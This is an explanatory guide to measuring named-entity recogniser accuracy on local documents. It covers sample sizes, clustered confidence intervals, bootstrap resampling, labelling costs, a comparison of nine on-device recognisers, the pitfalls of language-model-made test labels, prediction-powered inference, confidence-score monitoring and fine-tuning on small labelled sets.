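An organisation can use published scores to shortlist recognisers, but it can't tell from them how many names a recogniser will miss in the organisation's documents. The text, the list of types and the labelling rules all differ from the benchmark's, and any one of them can change F1 by tens of points. A local test measures their combined effect. People label the names in a sample of the documents the recogniser will process, and a program compares the recogniser's output with their labels. A few hundred names are enough to tell a recall of 90% from one of 75%, but not from one of 88%.

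### Setting up the test

The organisation first has to know what decision the result will inform. A hospital that wants to release patient notes needs to measure recall on patients' names, since a missed name can reveal a patient's identity. A publisher building a searchable archive may care more about precision on company names. The decision also determines which entity types the schema needs to separate. Towns and countries, for example, can share a type if nobody will treat them differently.

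It helps to decide early how much exact boundaries matter. *Is Boundary Annotation Necessary?* (Andrade, Yada and Aramaki, 2024) names boundaries as one of the most common sources of disagreement between annotators, who may differ over whether a modifier belongs to the name. If "the Red Cross" and "Red Cross" are equally useful, the test should report both strict F1 and a count that accepts overlapping mentions.

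The procedure then goes like this:

1. Write a rule and a few examples for each type, including the awkward cases.
2. Draw whole documents at random from the live stream, in the form in which the recogniser will receive them. Keep the scanning errors, the page headers and the documents that contain no names.
3. Have someone label every name without seeing any recogniser's output.
4. Have a second person label part of the sample independently, then settle the differences.
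5. Run the recogniser and compute precision and recall for each type.
6. Repeat with fresh documents at regular intervals, and whenever the source of the text changes.

The sample has to be random because people who pick documents by hand tend to pick clean, typical ones. Very long documents are an exception to the rule about whole documents. The 52 company filings that Au and colleagues labelled contain about 170 names each, so two filings would supply more than 300 names but show how the recogniser performs on only two companies' filings. Random pages from thirty filings would be far more informative.

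Checking only what the recogniser marked is quicker than step 3, but it measures only precision. *Automated identification of contextually relevant biomedical entities with grounded LLMs* has this limitation. The researchers asked the people who wrote six articles to judge the terms that language models had proposed, and acknowledge that they could not identify terms the models had missed.

For step 4, *Universal NER v2* (Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues, 2026) asks for two annotators on at least 5% of each dataset, with some exceptions, and reports that even a small overlap can expose misunderstood guidelines. But in a local test with 300 names, 5% is only 15 names, so a third of the sample would be safer. On the paper's Korean test set, agreement between annotators was 94.5 for persons and 44.3 for organisations. When agreement on a type is as low as 44.3, its rules need more work before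 anyone scores a recogniser on it.

One system's scores can differ widely between entity types. In *DANSK and DaCy 2.6.0*, the largest Danish recogniser had an F1 of 99 on sums of money and 55 on facilities.

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for evaluating AI systems, points out that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for one sample size chosen in advance. Someone who keeps adding documents until the score passes 90 is too likely to get there by chance. It is better to fix the size of each round of testing before starting it.

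### How many names to label

Recall is a proportion, so the usual formula for its margin of error applies. With recall $r$ on $n$ independent names, the 95% interval is roughly

$$r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

A recall of 0.90 on 300 names therefore has a margin of error of about 3.4 points either way. The margin for precision is calculated the same way, with $n$ as the number of mentions the recogniser marked.

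Names in the same document are seldom independent, though. A recogniser that misses an unusual company name in the first line of a letter will probably miss it in the rest too. Treating these errors as independent makes the confidence intervals too narrow. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns of the same problem in tests of language models that ask several questions about one passage.

If each document has $m$ names, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for names in the same document, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

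$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With ten names per document and a correlation of 0.1, $D$ is 1.9. The margin is multiplied by the square root of $D$, which raises it from 3.4 to about 4.7 points, and the 300 names carry as much information as 158 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, they would carry only as much as 30, one per document. The 0.1 is an illustration, since the true correlation varies with the text and the recogniser.

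| Names in the sample | Margin if independent | Margin with ten per document, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9 points | 8.1 points |
| 300 | 3.4 points | 4.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 2.6 points |

*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that whether to adjust depends on how researchers drew the sample or ran the experiment. The procedure here samples whole documents, so the standard errors need the adjustment.

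These margins apply to each type separately. If the sample contains only 30 court names, the margin on their recall is about 11 points even before any adjustment for grouping.

A perfect result also leaves some doubt. If the recogniser misses none of 300 independent names, the highest miss rate $q$ still consistent with that result, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

$$(1 - q)^{300} = 0.05$$

which gives a $q$ of almost exactly 1%. With the grouping above, it is nearly 2%. In the 7,464 names of the child protection reports described earlier, a miss rate of 1% would leave about 75 names exposed.

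### Resampling by document

F1 combines precision and recall, so it has no equally simple formula. The standard solution is the bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the one at hand:

1. For each document, record the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives.
2. Draw as many documents as the sample contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
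3. Add up the counts and compute F1.
4. Repeat a few thousand times, sort the results and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% interval.

Drawing documents instead of sentences keeps related names together, so the interval accounts for the grouping without an estimate of $\rho$. To compare two recognisers, the program scores both on each new sample and records the difference. This cancels much of the random variation between samples, since a sample full of hard documents lowers both scores.

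The bootstrap fails when the recogniser makes no errors. Every new sample drawn from a perfect result is also perfect, so the interval would run from 100 to 100. The calculation for zero misses is the right one in that case.

### What the labelling costs

Labelling a local sample is a matter of days, though people often object that it is too expensive. *Sample Size Considerations for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Majdik, Graham and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which experts took 10 to 30 seconds per sentence to label names. The filings of Au and colleagues contain three names for every four sentences, so 300 names would take about 400 sentences, or between 67 and 200 minutes. Legal sentences are long and may take more time. The rest of the time goes on writing the rules, labelling a third of the sample twice and settling disagreements.

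The objection is stronger for rare types. If a type occurs once in 200 sentences, finding 300 examples means reading 60,000 sentences, which would take 167 to 500 hours at the same speed. Sampling more heavily from documents likely to contain the type can reduce the reading. An insurer interested in court names could sample lawyers' letters at ten times the normal rate, then give each letter a tenth of the normal weight in the final figures.

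### Nine recognisers on three kinds of text

In *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition*, Chaganti (2026) compared benchmark scores with results on a locally collected set of articles. The nine recognisers were small enough to run on one Apple computer, and none was trained further for the test. They were spaCy's small conventional tagger, three versions of GLiNER, which lets the user describe the wanted entity types in words, and five language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

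The test text consisted of 300 sentences from CoNLL-2003, 300 from WNUT-17 and 93 web articles from 24 news feeds, many of them about technology. The articles contain 1,760 names. A typical article is about 4,000 characters long, compared with 52 characters for a typical CoNLL sentence in the sample.

| Recogniser | F1, CoNLL-2003 | F1, WNUT-17 | F1, web articles | Seconds per article | Unusable output, articles |
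|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy, small | 59.5 | 26.1 | 38.5 | 0.1 | 0% |
| GLiNER-small | 69.8 | 54.5 | 49.7 | 1.0 | 0% |
| GLiNER-medium | 70.6 | 45.2 | 47.9 | 1.7 | 0% |
| GLiNER-large | 73.9 | 59.9 | 60.3 | 4.0 | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40.8 | 23.6 | 24.3 | 2.7 | 27% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.2 | 48.5 | 53.2 | 3.6 | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 75.3 | 50.6 | 68.4 | 5.1 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 39.8 | 26.4 | 21.7 | 5.5 | 14% |
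| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 71.2 | 46.1 | 57.8 | 28.3 | 5% |

Anyone choosing by CoNLL-2003 scores would have picked Qwen3-4B, which also did best on the web articles, 8 points ahead of GLiNER-large. On WNUT-17's social media posts, however, it came third, 9 points behind, while GLiNER-small, fifth on CoNLL-2003, came second. Between CoNLL-2003 and the articles, only GLiNER-medium and Qwen3-1.7B swapped places. The ranking on CoNLL-2003, a news benchmark, was therefore a good guide to the ranking on other edited text and a weaker one for posts.

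It was a poorer guide to the scores themselves. From CoNLL-2003 to the articles, Qwen3-4B lost 7 points and spaCy lost 21.

The last column shows that Qwen3-0.6B never finished writing a valid answer on 27% of the articles, a failure that a test on single sentences could easily miss. Raising its output limit from 1,200 to 4,000 tokens lowered that figure only to 25%.

The samples are small, so most scores have 95% intervals of 4 or 5 points either side. Qwen3-4B's lead of 1.4 points on CoNLL-2003 is too small to show that it is the better recogniser. GLiNER-small's lead of 9.3 points over GLiNER-medium on WNUT-17 is clear (the interval for the difference runs from 6 to 12 points), but its lead of 1.7 points on the articles could be chance. According to the paper's statistics, every sampled benchmark sentence contains at least one name, so the recognisers couldn't lose points for false alarms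 in sentences without names, which are common in real text.

Chaganti is also the paper's sole author. In a second table, the three GLiNER models score 51.7, 50.0 and 61.9 on the articles, about 2 points higher than in the first, with no explanation for the difference. The order of the nine recognisers is the same with either set of scores.

### Test labels from language models

To label the web articles, Chaganti had three large language models mark the names and kept each name that at least two of them agreed on. The models came from different families than the recognisers under test. Human annotators then corrected the labels in all 93 articles. Scored against the corrected version, the machine labels had an F1 of 95.2, with a precision of 98.7% and a recall of 91.9%.

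Chaganti calls this figure an upper bound because the annotators started from the machine labels and may have accepted some that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. They added 143 names and deleted 22. The same method scored only 83.4 on CoNLL-2003 and 74.9 on WNUT-17 when compared with the benchmarks' human labels, which were made without these models. The benchmarks' rules and errors account for part of that difference.

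The machine labels also favoured language models. After the human corrections, all three GLiNER models scored 3 to 4 points higher and all five language models scored lower, by up to 3 points. GLiNER-large overtook DeepSeek-R1-8B. It had been finding names that the labelling models missed, which had counted as false alarms. If the lower GLiNER scores in the first table are correct, the GLiNER gains shrink to 1 to 2 points, but GLiNER-large still overtakes DeepSeek-R1-8B.

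Having people check a model's labels, rather than label the text from scratch, can inflate that model's score. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled the themes of community conversations, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. GPT-4 had an F1 of 47 against labels from people who had seen no suggestions, and 79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions also saved no time. Annotators took 54 seconds per item without them and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, though they also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions.

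Themes are more subjective than names, and studies of more clear-cut tasks are more favourable:

- Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, found that starting from a program's output made grammatical annotation faster and more consistent without lowering its quality.
- *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* describes a similar result for identifying details in 2,100 pathology reports, but warns that a poor tool could lower quality.
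- In a small user study, *AnnoABSA* (2026) reports that suggestions cut the time per example from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds when people labelled opinions in text.
- For *Digital Registrar*, two pathologists relabelled 196 cancer cases without a language model's draft, and their agreement with each other barely changed. They had labelled the same cases with the draft before, however, so some of its influence could have remained.

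For names, the greater danger is that checkers overlook mentions missing from the draft. In *Beyond Agreement*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on biomedical text. Mentions that all eight agreed on were correct 94% of the time but made up only 11.5% of the gold labels. About 12% of the gold mentions in the test documents were proposed by none of the eight models, so a checker who looked only at the proposals would not find them.

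Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between people. Standard methods for combining annotators' votes assume that annotators err independently, and *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) notes that language models with shared training data violate this assumption.

Models can also apply the rules differently from people. Blevins and colleagues gave three language models the same guidelines as their human annotators. On one English set, GPT-5 mini marked 1,262 names, while people marked 682. Across all the languages, the best of the three models, Claude Sonnet 4, averaged an F1 of 49.7 against the human labels, while two people averaged 74.1 against each other. These models date from 2025, and the researchers deliberately left the prompts untuned, so better results are probably possible now.

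Using a model to approve or reject existing labels has similar risks. In *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026), a study of Luxembourgish, GPT-5 handled sentences without names almost perfectly, while Gemma 3 27B rejected all 60.

A sensible compromise in a local NER test is to have people label the text first and then review only the places where their labels differ from the model's. The first labels stay independent of the model, and the review recovers some of the names that a tired reader missed. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from text, showed annotators the model's answer only after they had given their own, and this helped catch things they had overlooked.

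### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

A small human-labelled sample can also correct a large machine-labelled one. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains the method, called prediction-powered inference. Suppose that $L$ documents have both a result based on human labels, $Z_j$, and one based on machine labels, $g_j$, while $U$ further documents have only the machine-based one. The estimate of the true average is

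$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{j=L+1}^{L+U} g_j + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\left(Z_j - \lambda g_j\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the machine labels count. If $\lambda$ is 1, the first term is the machine-based average and the second corrects it by its average error.

For example, a recogniser might make no mistakes in 80% of 5,000 letters when scored against machine labels. In another 100 letters, that share is 82% by the machine labels and 74% by human labels. The corrected estimate is 80 + (74 − 82), or 72%. The two machine-label figures can also be multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, which is 1 in this example. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the machine labels are badly skewed, and a suitable $\lambda$ gives a confidence interval no wider than the human labels alone would.

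Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judging model is no more accurate than the model under test, no such correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. They found even smaller savings in practice. The limit doesn't apply if the judge is more accurate, as a large language model judging a small tagger may well be.

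### Confidence scores as a warning sign

Many recognisers give a confidence score to each mention they find. Monitoring these scores can't fully replace labelling text, because a name the recogniser missed normally has no score in the output.

Among the mentions GLiNER marked in Chaganti's study, a correct one had a higher confidence score than a wrong one in 76% to 86% of random pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. But the scores were far too high to read as probabilities, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 24 to 47 points. Dropping low-confidence mentions usually raised F1 by 1 to 6 points, and by 13 or 14 for GLiNER-medium on WNUT-17 and the articles. Choosing the cut-off required labelled examples.

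GLiNER-small's confidence also tended to be higher on sentences where its F1 was higher. It had no clear relation to the share of unfamiliar names in a sentence, so Chaganti concludes that it can't be used to detect unfamiliar text. The evidence for this is weak. A name counts as unfamiliar if it is absent from the benchmark's training set, but GLiNER-small wasn't trained on that set in this study. In WNUT-17, 98% of the names are unfamiliar by this measure, so there is almost no variation to detect.

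Zheng, Li and colleagues provide a better test in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift* (2026). They fine-tuned BERT on about 1,000 sentences from financial agreements filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, then tried it on other text. The last column shows how often a correct mention had higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Test text | F1 | Correct mention ranked higher |
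|---|---|---|
| Filings | 70.3 | 92% |
| Financial news | 38.3 | 63% |
| General tweets | 24.1 | 62% |

Confidence scores separated right from wrong very well on familiar text, but not much better than chance on other text. With a small language model, keeping only the 40% of sentences in filings with the highest confidence cut the share containing an error from 34% to under 2%. On tweets, about 95% of the model's sentences contained an error, and no confidence cut-off left a usefully large clean set. Zheng and colleagues therefore advise checking any threshold on labelled text of the same kind as the text the recogniser will process.

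The average confidence may be more useful than the individual scores for detecting a drop in accuracy. Zheng and colleagues' calibration figures imply that BERT's average was at least 56% on filings and at most 46% on financial news, so the fall would have been visible without any labels. A fall like that is a good reason to label a fresh sample. GLiNER's inflated scores show that other recognisers can give wrong answers with high confidence, so a steady average doesn't prove that accuracy has held up.

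Some recent large models state their confidence more accurately than others. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) measured this on 15 text-labelling tasks, none of them described as NER. Three recent Claude models had a typical calibration error of 7 or 8 points, while the other 16 language models all exceeded 15.

Goh and Mueller, whose company sells such tools, have a language model check each output in five separate calls. Some calls rate the whole output, and others rate individual fields. They describe customers who send the least trusted 1% to 5% of cases to people and automate the rest. This can catch errors in daily work, but counting the errors in those cases can't replace measuring the overall error rate, because the cases aren't a random sample.

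### Training on a few hundred local sentences

If no recogniser on the shortlist is good enough, you can label more text to fine-tune one. Majdik and colleagues measured how much labelling is worthwhile. They used statements of authors' financial interests from medical journals and labelled only persons and organisations. Before fine-tuning, a RoBERTa recogniser labelled the author "Sunakawa Y" as an organisation.

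In one study, researchers drew 2,500 training sets of 5 to 1,031 sentences from 343 statements and used them to fine-tune four models, which they tested on 147 other statements. RoBERTa-large scored between 44 and 96, depending on the training set. Adding more sentences brought it little further gain after around 439, and the other three models levelled off at 448 to 527. Training sets also worked best when they had about as many names per sentence as the text the model would be used on, so choosing only sentences full of names is a mistake.

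These thresholds are probably too low for harder tasks. Disclosure statements are formulaic, and Majdik and colleagues expect less familiar entity types to need more examples. On CrossNER's more specialised types, BERT averaged only 61 after training on 100 or 200 sentences.

A recogniser can be adapted to local text even without hand-labelled examples from it. In *Named Entity Recognition without Labelled Data*, Lison, Hubin and colleagues (2020) applied many rough automatic labellers to the target text, used a statistical model to estimate how reliable each one was, and trained a tagger on the merged labels. The tagger scored about 7 points higher than a neural recogniser trained on a different kind of text. *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* uses a small hand-labelled set as examples in a language model's prompt, and the model then labels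 a much larger collection. In one version, the model labels each low-confidence sentence twice more and the majority answer is used.

Machine-made labels like these are safer for training than for testing, because a human-labelled test set will show whether they helped. The training and test sets must come from different documents, or the recogniser will have seen some of the test names in training. At 10 to 30 seconds per sentence, labelling 450 training sentences and 400 test sentences once would take between two and a half and seven hours. An organisation that has time to label only one set should label the test set, because it needs that set to tell whether fine-tuning or a different recogniser improved the results.
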